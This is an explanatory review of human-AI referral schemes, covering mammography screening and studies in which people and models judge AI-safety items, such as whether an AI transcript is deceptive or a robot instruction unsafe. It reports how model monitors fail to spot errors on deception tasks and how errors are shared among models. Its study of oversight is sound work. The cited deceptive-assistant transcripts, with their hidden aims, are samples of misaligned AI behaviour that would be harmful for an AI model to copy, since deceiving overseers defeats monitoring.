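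The team also separately analyzed the items on which the AI was least confident, the lowest tenth of most datasets and the lowest fifth of one. On the 122 such items in the test set, unaided individuals were right 28.4% of the time, the human vote 35.2% and the AI 37.7%, so sending all of these items to people would have lowered accuracy. An oracle would have reached 53.3%.

Showing raters the AI's two most likely answers raised individual accuracy on these items to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain could be chance.

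### Safety-related tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items again asked whether an AI was being deceptive. Others asked whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, which of two replies a user had preferred, or whether statements about a culture were true. Three raters judged each item unaided, three more judged it with one kind of AI assistance, and another three judged it with a second kind. In total, 416 people gave 35,613 judgements.

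The team chose tasks that were hard for AI. They reviewed more than forty candidate datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They excluded several tests of monitoring because the model already scored above 95%. The results therefore come from tasks on which AI made many errors for people to correct, and people would have less to add on many other tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the items, and the vote of unaided raters was right on 62.5%. An oracle would have been right on 78.0%. The error correlation between people and a model was 0.41, within the range found in the screening records, while the correlation between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 0.60. People could therefore correct more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini could, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate than people.

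The referral rules captured little of this potential. The team tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of confidence, a way of rescaling that measure, and a pairing of raters with a model. For each, they counted only the rule that did best on the test items, which biases the results in favor of referral. The average result was still 0.3 points below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

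Across all 3,163 test items, Sonnet alone was right on 67.0%, unaided people on 64.6%, and the best of three rules for combining them on 68.0%. The gain over Sonnet alone was only about 1 point out of a possible 12, but its 95% interval excludes zero, so the combination did achieve complementarity over the test set as a whole.

The two results differ because the average compares each configuration with whichever did better alone on that dataset, the model or people, and because half of the configurations use assisted raters. On the robot instructions, for example, Sonnet scored 78.3% and people scored 84.7%. Referral raised Sonnet's score to 79.3%, but leaving every instruction to people would have scored 5.4 points higher.

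The net gain of about 30 items came from two datasets, with about 12 from the 240 web-search questions and 18 from the 1,227 questions about cultures. Gains and losses on the other datasets roughly cancelled out. The gain on web-search questions depended on the AI. With the same human answers, referral raised Sonnet's score from 81.2% to 86.2%, but Gemini scored 89.2% alone and at most 89.6% with referral.

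#### When raters had help

One form of assistance showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short justification. The other used Gemini to break the task into smaller questions and fill in the answers it was confident about. Neither changed overall human accuracy much (from 62.5% to 61.7% and 64.5%), but both changed which items people got right:

| Accuracy of the human vote | Unaided | With assistance |
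|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong, raters saw possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini wrong, raters saw smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On items that the models got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points. Assisted raters thus agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because the team collected the assisted and unassisted judgements in separate studies and can't show that it assigned people at random. The table also sorts items by answers the models gave separately, which could differ from the advice a rater saw.

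### Too few correctable errors

A referral scheme can fail because the AI makes few mistakes that people would correct. The share of such items is

correctable errors = AI's error rate × people's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong

The share of items that the AI gets wrong and people get right can be small because the AI is rarely wrong or because people are rarely right when it is. This share was 8.9% for Xu and colleagues and 12.7% (34.7% × 36.7%) for Shi and colleagues. The table shows the joint outcomes calculated from the published accuracies. Its first row assumes that the 8.9% applies to the test items.

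| | Both right | Only the AI | Only people | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, all test items | 41% | 28% | 9% | 22% |
| Xu and colleagues, AI least confident | 20% | 18% | 16% | 47% |
| Shi and colleagues, all items | 50% | 16% | 13% | 22% |

In the top row, the AI alone is right on about three items for every one that only people get right. Referring items at random would therefore lose about three right answers for each one gained. A useful rule has to find a group of items on which people do better than the AI, and with such a large overall gap, that group may be small or hard to recognise. The bottom row is much more favourable to referral, because the number of items that only people get right is close to the number that only the AI gets right.

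The 9% is still large enough that an oracle would have raised the accuracy in the top row from 69% to about 78%, while the real rules gained 0.4 points. A shortage of correctable errors limits what referral can achieve, but it can't explain why the rules missed most of them.

Assistance can create a shortage of correctable errors. When raters saw Sonnet's possible answers, these errors fell from 12.7% of all items to 7.1% (34.7% × 20.6%). The smaller questions from Gemini made people more accurate overall, but the ceiling for combining their answers with Gemini's fell from 76.6% to about 71%, a loss that a developer looking only at the raters' accuracy would have missed.

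### Confidence that does not discriminate

Referral helps little if the rule can't find the errors that people could correct. A rule based on the AI's confidence needs discrimination, meaning the confidence score is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This can be measured with the AUC, as in the screening studies, by comparing right and wrong answers instead of exams with and without cancer. An AUC of 0.5 again means the score is no better than guessing.

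An AI can be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. Suppose it judges 100 sentences, gets 80 right and gives 80% confidence for every one. Its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't help decide which sentences to refer to a human.

Suppose another AI also gets 80 right but is badly overconfident. It states 99% confidence on 60 sentences and gets 57 of them right, and it states 95% on the other 40 but gets only 23 right. If people are right on three quarters of each group, referring the 40 sentences gives 30 right answers instead of 23 and raises the total from 80 to 87. Recalibration would lower the 99% to 95% and the 95% to 57.5%. The cut-off would move too, but the same 40 sentences would go to people, so the total would still be 87.

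Better calibration therefore doesn't necessarily improve referral. The usual methods rescale the scores without changing their order, so a rule with a single cut-off can refer only the same groups of items as before. Calibration matters when a rule compares the AI's confidence with something else, such as a rater's confidence or the cost of a referral in Chow's rule, but even then it can't add information that the original score lacks.

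Xu and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.8 on a mixture of tasks but about 0.5 on the deception tasks. They tried 39 versions of the confidence score, 20 of them recalibrated, and none did noticeably better than guessing on the deception tasks. In one of the deception datasets, the AI was wrong about 40% of the time while highly confident. Some of these apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. The team labeled a transcript harmless if the assistant had not achieved its hidden aim, so an AI judge that correctly noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong.

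Shi and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. The level of agreement among the human raters predicted whether their vote was right with an AUC of 0.64.

Confidence scores can look more useful than they are when they are tested on a mixture of tasks. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 factual questions and 50 of 100 puzzles right, and states 90% confidence for every factual question and 50% for every puzzle. Over all 200 items the AUC is 0.74, counting ties as half. Within each kind of task it is 0.5, so the score would not help a service that handles only puzzles choose which answers to refer. Calibration measured over a mixture can mislead in the same way. When Shi and colleagues rescaled the models' scores using all datasets together, the overall calibration error fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but within single datasets it stayed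 between 0.14 and 0.18.

The errors that matter most for safety may be the hardest to find this way. On unsafe robot instructions, a rule comparing levels of agreement missed 39 of Sonnet's mistakes that people could have corrected, because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time. In the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions, this rule and two others that read only the question all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. In the other five datasets, all three missed only 3% or 4%.

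Better scores may be possible. Shi and colleagues trained an extra component to predict whether answers from Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, were right. On two safety-related datasets from the earlier study, the component's within-dataset AUC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement among five answers. They did not find that this consistently improved referral.

### People who are weaker on the referred items

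Referral can fail even when a score finds the AI's mistakes, because people may be no better on the same items. As in the screening example, referral beats the AI alone only if people do better than the AI on the referred items. They did in the fact-checking study. However, referring Xu and colleagues' 122 low-confidence items to the human vote would have given 3 fewer right answers than the AI alone, or about 11 fewer with a single rater per item.

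GPT-5-mini's confidence did help identify its errors here. It was wrong on 62% of the items it was least sure about, compared with 31% of all test items. But those items were also harder for people, and the accuracy of their vote fell from 49.9% to 35.2%. The AI's lead shrank from 19 points to 2.5. Both were wrong on nearly half of these items, and most of the raters' effort would have gone into questions they couldn't answer. Jain and colleagues found a more favourable pattern, in which human accuracy fell less than the AI's as the AI became less sure.

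Whether people outperform the AI on items it is uncertain about also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. Among the cultural questions, only people were right on 33 and only Sonnet on 17; among the reasoning problems, the counts were 11 and 17. A single cut-off for both datasets would send people some items on which they tend to do better than Sonnet and others on which they tend to do worse.

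This suggests referring items by their content as well as by the AI's confidence. Xu and colleagues had found that in the web-search dataset, all 12 questions that only people answered correctly needed just one search, while the AI did better on questions that required several linked facts. Shi and colleagues turned these and similar observations into written rules and had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, apply them to the new items. Averaged over the eight datasets, the rules scored about 1 point lower than leaving everything to the same AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 4.6 points higher than the AI on one deception dataset, though people alone did better still, and 6.9 points lower on the cultural questions.

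Shi and colleagues also trained a rule on records of when people and Qwen had been right, which is closer to learning to defer. They had only 794 training questions, which is few for a method that must learn the strengths of both people and the model. Of the 3,147 test questions, the rule sent 95.8% to people. People and Qwen together got 13 more right than people would have without the AI.

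## Which design choices make the errors of AI and reviewers more or less alike?

Some cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer, whatever the design. But designers can affect how many errors the two share by choosing whether reviewers see the AI's opinion, what the AI learns from, what information each side has, and whether a second AI checks the first. Researchers have run experiments on showing people the AI's opinion and on giving them extra information. In screening, claims about the other two choices rest mostly on argument.

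### Showing reviewers the AI's opinion

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer tends to move towards it. In the example of 1,000 cancers, the AI referred 400. Radiologists found 80 of these that the AI missed, the AI found 48 that the radiologists missed, and both missed 52. If the radiologists saw the AI's answers and switched to them in a quarter of the disagreements, they would find 12 more cancers but miss 20 they would otherwise have found. Their total would fall from 300 to 292, and shared errors would rise from 52 to 72. To break even, they would have to accept the AI's corrections at about 1.7 times the rate at which they accept its mistakes (80/48).

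Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. They read some with the AI's probability for each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. In part of the experiment, radiologists read the same patient's X-rays all four ways, at least two weeks apart. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the team measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

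The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent but did harm when it was uncertain, and uncertain cases are the ones a referral scheme sends to people.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's score. Their main example was airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. At very high costs, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's opinion. The allocation that minimized losses from wrong decisions also saved about half of the radiologists' time. The team concludes that radiologists and the AI should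 mostly decide separate cases rather than work on the same ones together.

This supports decision referral, but it is a calculation from experimental readings, not a trial of a referral scheme. It covers one condition at a time and doesn't allow for radiologists reading differently once they know the AI has kept the easy cases. Individual radiologists also varied widely around the average, and 48% of them did better with the AI's help.

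#### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests on the same facts as one's own opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of how large this mistake can be. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. The chance of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two independent flags. But if the doctor and the AI are both reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds no evidence, so the chance is still 6.5%.

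Agarwal and colleagues found signs of correlation neglect in the radiologists they studied, who also gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and their own had a weight of 0.88, where 1 would be correct for both. Even with so little weight, the AI's advice could do harm because it sometimes pushed the radiologists in the wrong direction.

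Suppose 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. On its own, that figure should raise suspicion. But a radiologist who has already seen strong signs of the condition would expect an AI looking at the same image to give a much higher figure, so 30% should make them less sure. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own would instead become more sure.

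The team sorted the readings by how treating the AI as independent would change the radiologist's estimate. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict (0 or 1), and it averaged 0.22 over the whole experiment.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
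| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, which fits the lack of an average gain.

#### Low, middle and high overlap

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when advice helps a person who neglects correlation. In its model, the person estimates a number, and the loss is the squared error. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The strength of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let the strengths be *k* for what everyone knows beforehand, *h* for the person and *a* for the AI, and let *T* be their sum. The expected losses are:

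- person alone: 1/(*k* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*k* + *a*)
- person with the AI's advice: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The last term is the loss due to overlap, which includes both the new information the AI fails to add and the harm from counting old information twice. Setting *k* and *h* to 1 in the formulas gives the results below for three levels of overlap. Each cell shows the range of the AI's strength, *a*, in which that arrangement has the lowest loss.

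| Overlap | Person alone | Person with advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.3) | Never | Below 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Middle (λ = 0.6) | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| High (λ = 0.9) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is low, which always means λ below 0.5, even weak advice helps. In the middle range, weak advice does harm, so people should see the AI's opinion only once the AI reaches a certain strength. When overlap is high, advice is never the best option, and the job should pass directly from the person to the AI once the AI is stronger. High overlap starts at λ = 0.75 with these numbers and somewhere between 0.5 and 1 in general.

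A person who correctly accounted for the overlap could never do worse with the advice than without it, so the harm in the table comes entirely from correlation neglect. Training or a better display might reduce that neglect. The regimes are theoretical, and the paper leaves measuring λ in real work to later research. The result for radiologists resembles the bottom row, where advice is rarely worth showing, but radiologists also give the AI's evidence too little weight, a second bias that the model leaves out.

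#### What to say about a referred case

Reviewers can be told that the AI referred a case without being shown its answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Each participant saw 80 photographs that the AI had referred: 20 with no message, 20 with a note saying that the AI had referred them, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Participants were significantly more accurate when they were told about the referral but not shown the prediction.

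The team had chosen the 80 photographs so that the AI was right on only half of them. Its predictions were therefore no more accurate than a coin toss, which makes hiding the predictions look better than it would in most schemes. In the example of 1,000 cancers, the AI finds 67% of the referred cancers.

There is also evidence that telling reviewers the AI was unsure can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions about written cases. Withholding the AI's less reliable predictions partly undid the damage from bad advice, but clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, which in screening would be missed cancers. The wildlife and clinical results can both be right, since the tasks and the people were so different, but a screening programme can't assume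 that radiologists will be more careful when told the AI was unsure.

#### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies of people and AI working together. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better, as in the clinical datasets of Campagner and colleagues.

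Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar result in an update covering 420 papers and limited to generative AI. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better, people or AI. Part of that shortfall may be a statistical artifact, because picking the better of two noisy results after the fact inflates the baseline. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. That is encouraging for referral, but it comes from comparing different experiments, and referral divides up cases rather than parts of a task. AI agents did nearly all of the review's searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

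Both meta-analyses measure performance, not shared errors, so they can't show whether human-AI combinations fell short because people copied the AI's mistakes or ignored its correct answers.

Agreement can also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI is right, or they may have stopped checking so closely, and we can't tell which from agreement rates alone. If they were checking less closely, a joint outcome table made when the AI was new would understate the errors that radiologists and the AI share two years later.

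#### When advice helps a reader find a lesion

The chest X-ray experiment showed radiologists a probability for each condition but did not mark a place on the image. A mark, unlike a probability, can direct a reader to a specific area they missed. In the cases that van Winkel and colleagues studied, people seemed to overlook some suspicious areas, and a reader who never looked at an area has no opinion about it for the AI to distort. In PRAIM, the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had judged the exam normal. Referral without advice would leave such a cancer undetected if the radiologist who received the exam overlooked it.

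A programme may get both benefits if radiologists record their own judgement before they see the AI's marks. Their first reading is then independent, and the marks can only change their judgement afterwards. The safety net works this way, although a late mark can still persuade a radiologist to recall a healthy woman.

Researchers have measured how advice changes accuracy, including in randomised experiments. They have less often counted shared errors, though the studies of assisted raters by Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues came close to counting them.

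### Choosing the labels the AI learns from

An AI learns to recognise cancer from past exams labelled positive or negative. The labels can come from the radiologists' decisions or from what happened to the women later. This choice determines how the AI learns to treat the radiologists' mistakes.

| What counts as positive in training | An exam that led to a false alarm | An exam with a cancer that radiologists missed |
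|---|---|---|
| Radiologists recalled the woman | Positive | Negative |
| Screening led to a cancer diagnosis | Negative | Negative |
| Cancer diagnosed at screening or before the next one was due | Negative | Positive |

Training an AI on reviewers' recall decisions rewards it for repeating both their false alarms and their missed cancers. Counting only screen-detected cancers as positive corrects the labels for the false alarms, because further tests showed that those women were healthy, but the AI still learns to treat the missed cancers as normal. Counting interval cancers as positive too corrects most of those labels.

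How much this matters depends on why radiologists miss cancers. Suppose 100 training exams show a dense mass and 100 show a faint distortion, and each group contains 25 cancers. Radiologists find 20 of the cancers with a mass but only 5 of those with a distortion. If the training labels count only cancers found at screening, the AI learns a risk of 20% for masses and 5% for distortions. With a cut-off at 10%, it flags the masses and clears the distortions, where radiologists miss most of the cancers. If the labels also include cancers diagnosed later, it learns the true risk of 25% for both groups and flags both.

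Now suppose that the radiologists' misses are random and that they find half of the cancers in each group. The AI learns 12.5% for both. That is too low, but it doesn't make the AI overlook one kind of cancer in particular, and a lower cut-off corrects it. Labels from radiologists' decisions therefore make the AI's errors more like theirs only to the extent that radiologists repeatedly miss the same kinds of cancer.

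Interval cancers are imperfect labels too, because some weren't visible on the screening exam. Labelling those exams positive could teach the AI to detect signs that people can't see, or just add noise. Leaving them out would make the labels depend again on radiologists' opinion of what counts as visible. Either way, an exam stays labelled normal if it contains a slow-growing cancer that isn't found at screening or in the next few years.

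*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* recommends training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. This makes sense for an AI that advises a person. It is riskier in decision referral, where the AI decides some cases alone and must also catch the obvious cancers. Training the AI jointly with the referral rule avoids this problem by focusing it on the cases it will decide.

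For mammograms, the argument about labels is plausible, but none of the screening studies described so far tested it. In the Danish comparison, Lunit's AI found more interval cancers than the first reader, but the AI was a finished product, so the comparison can't show whether the training labels were the reason. To test this directly, researchers would train the same network twice on the same images, once with screen-detected cancers only and once with interval cancers added. They would then run both versions on new exams with several years of follow-up and, for each version, count the cancers that it and the radiologists both missed.

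### Giving each side different information

Two reviewers who look at the same image will both miss what it doesn't show. If one of them also has other information, such as the patient's history, that reviewer may catch some of what the other misses.

The chest X-ray experiment also tested this. The AI used only the image, without the clinical history, which contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can resolve ambiguities in an image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. Radiologists who saw the history had 4.0% less error than those who didn't, whereas seeing the AI's opinion made no significant difference. Alur and colleagues likewise found that emergency doctors used information that their hospital's risk score lacked.

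The measured gain from clinical history may be slightly overstated, because the five specialists who set the standard had also seen the history. The history had no significant effect on the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's. The experiment thus measured an effect on accuracy but doesn't show that the two sides' errors became less alike. It also provides no evidence about earlier images, because the team chose only patients with no previous X-rays.

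The overlap coefficient λ helps show what might happen with earlier mammograms. Suppose the AI uses 10 pieces of evidence from the current exam and the radiologist knows 6 of them. Then λ is 0.6.

| Change | Pieces the AI uses | Of these, known to the radiologist | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Radiologist also gets clinical history | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| AI also gets 5 pieces that radiologists can't use | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
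| AI also gets 5 pieces from earlier mammograms that the radiologist already compares | 15 | 11 | 0.73 |

Giving the radiologist the patient's clinical history makes the radiologist better without changing how much of the AI's evidence duplicates the radiologist's. Teaching the AI to use earlier mammograms for comparison makes it better but also more like the radiologist. This could still be worthwhile if the AI then finds some of the cancers that both used to miss, because the best result they could achieve together would improve even though they agree more often. But a supplier's report that the new version is more accurate wouldn't show whether it finds those cancers or only the ones that radiologists were already finding.

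A difference in information is also easier to use for referral when the referral rule accounts for it. In the earlier example, adding screening history to the rule cut the errors from 40 to 25.

Another imaging method, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, could reveal cancers that don't show on the mammogram, which choosing between two readings of the mammogram cannot do. A programme could limit the cost by using it only for referred exams, but the AI tends to give low scores to cancers that don't show, so it might not refer the right women. The extra images would also produce false alarms. This is an argument about what could happen, since the experiments with radiologists described here measured the effect of clinical history, not of earlier mammograms or a second imaging method.

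### Adding a second AI before the human

To get double reading at low cost, a programme might run a second AI on every exam that the first one clears and send any that the second AI flags to radiologists. The value of this depends on whether the second AI finds the cancers that the first one missed.

In ten of the invented batches, or 100,000 exams, the first AI clears 60,000 exams containing 60 cancers, 20 of which double reading would have found. Suppose the second AI misses 30% of all cancers and flags 3% of healthy exams, and radiologists find a third of the cancers it passes to them. It flags 42 of the 60 cancers if its misses are unrelated to the first AI's, but might flag only 6 if it mostly misses the same ones.

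| | Unrelated misses | Mostly the same misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the second AI flags (of 60) | 42 | 6 |
| Of these, found by radiologists | 14 | 2 |
| Extra readings by radiologists | 3,680 | 3,610 |
| Readings per extra cancer | About 260 | About 1,800 |
| Cancers that nobody looks for | 18 | 54 |
| Risk of cancer when both AIs clear an exam | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 1,100 |

Ordinary double reading takes about 330 readings per cancer found in these batches. A second AI is a better use of radiologists' time than that if its misses are unrelated to the first AI's, but a far worse one if it repeats them. The bottom row shows how correlation neglect could mislead the people who run the programme. An exam cleared by the first AI had a 1 in 1,000 risk before the second AI read it. If the second AI mostly repeats the first one's misses, its agreement hardly changes that risk.

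#### How alike are the errors of language models?

Most recent evidence on errors shared between AI systems comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

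Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more. Buying the second AI from another supplier may therefore reduce shared errors less than hoped, especially if both products are accurate.

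This measure counts how often two wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong on the same question. In screening there are only two answers, so two wrong answers always match, and the number that matters is how often both are wrong. Studies of numerical estimates are closer to that question. If *n* estimates have errors that correlate at ρ, their average is as good as that of this many independent estimates:

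*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated quantities. By this formula, 30 of their answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.7. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters.

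Voting does not solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), when models that judge answers share blind spots, adding more judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

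#### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

When a programme uses two AIs and a radiologist, comparing them two at a time can mislead, because pairwise correlations don't show how many cancers all three miss. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of 100 cancers and every pair shares 8 misses, which gives a φ of 0.25 for each pair. If all three miss the same 8 cancers, an oracle that picks a correct reviewer whenever there is one finds 92. If each pair shares a different 8 and no cancer is missed by all three, the oracle finds all 100.

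*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. Chen also tested four rules for choosing which of 15 models should answer each question. The best single model was right on 92.3% of the questions, and always picking a correct model when there was one would have raised this to 96.7%. Three of the rules did no better than the best single model, and the fourth closed about a tenth of the gap, which could be chance. The study is a single-author preprint from a company, and 17 problems is a small number, but the limit itself follows from simple counting, as does the ceiling for two reviewers.

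Results so far suggest that a person is often a better second reviewer than another model. Both Shi and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues found a lower correlation between people and a model than between two models.

A second AI might be more useful if it works differently from the first. *Theoria* (2026) compares three automatic checkers of written reasoning, one of which is built differently from the other two. In each pair, both checkers erred on only 14% to 36% of the problems where at least one did. Accepting an answer only when the differently built checker and one of the others agreed raised the share of accepted answers that were right by 4 to 5 percentage points, to 95–96%. But this rule left more than half of the problems undecided, and a referral scheme would send those to people. The evidence is thin because only 15 problems produced any errors.

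Researchers have measured shared errors between language models many times, but those figures don't apply to mammography products, which learn from different data and do a different task. A programme considering a second AI can measure the overlap by running both products on past exams with follow-up. It needs to count the cancers that the first AI cleared, the second would flag, and radiologists would then find.
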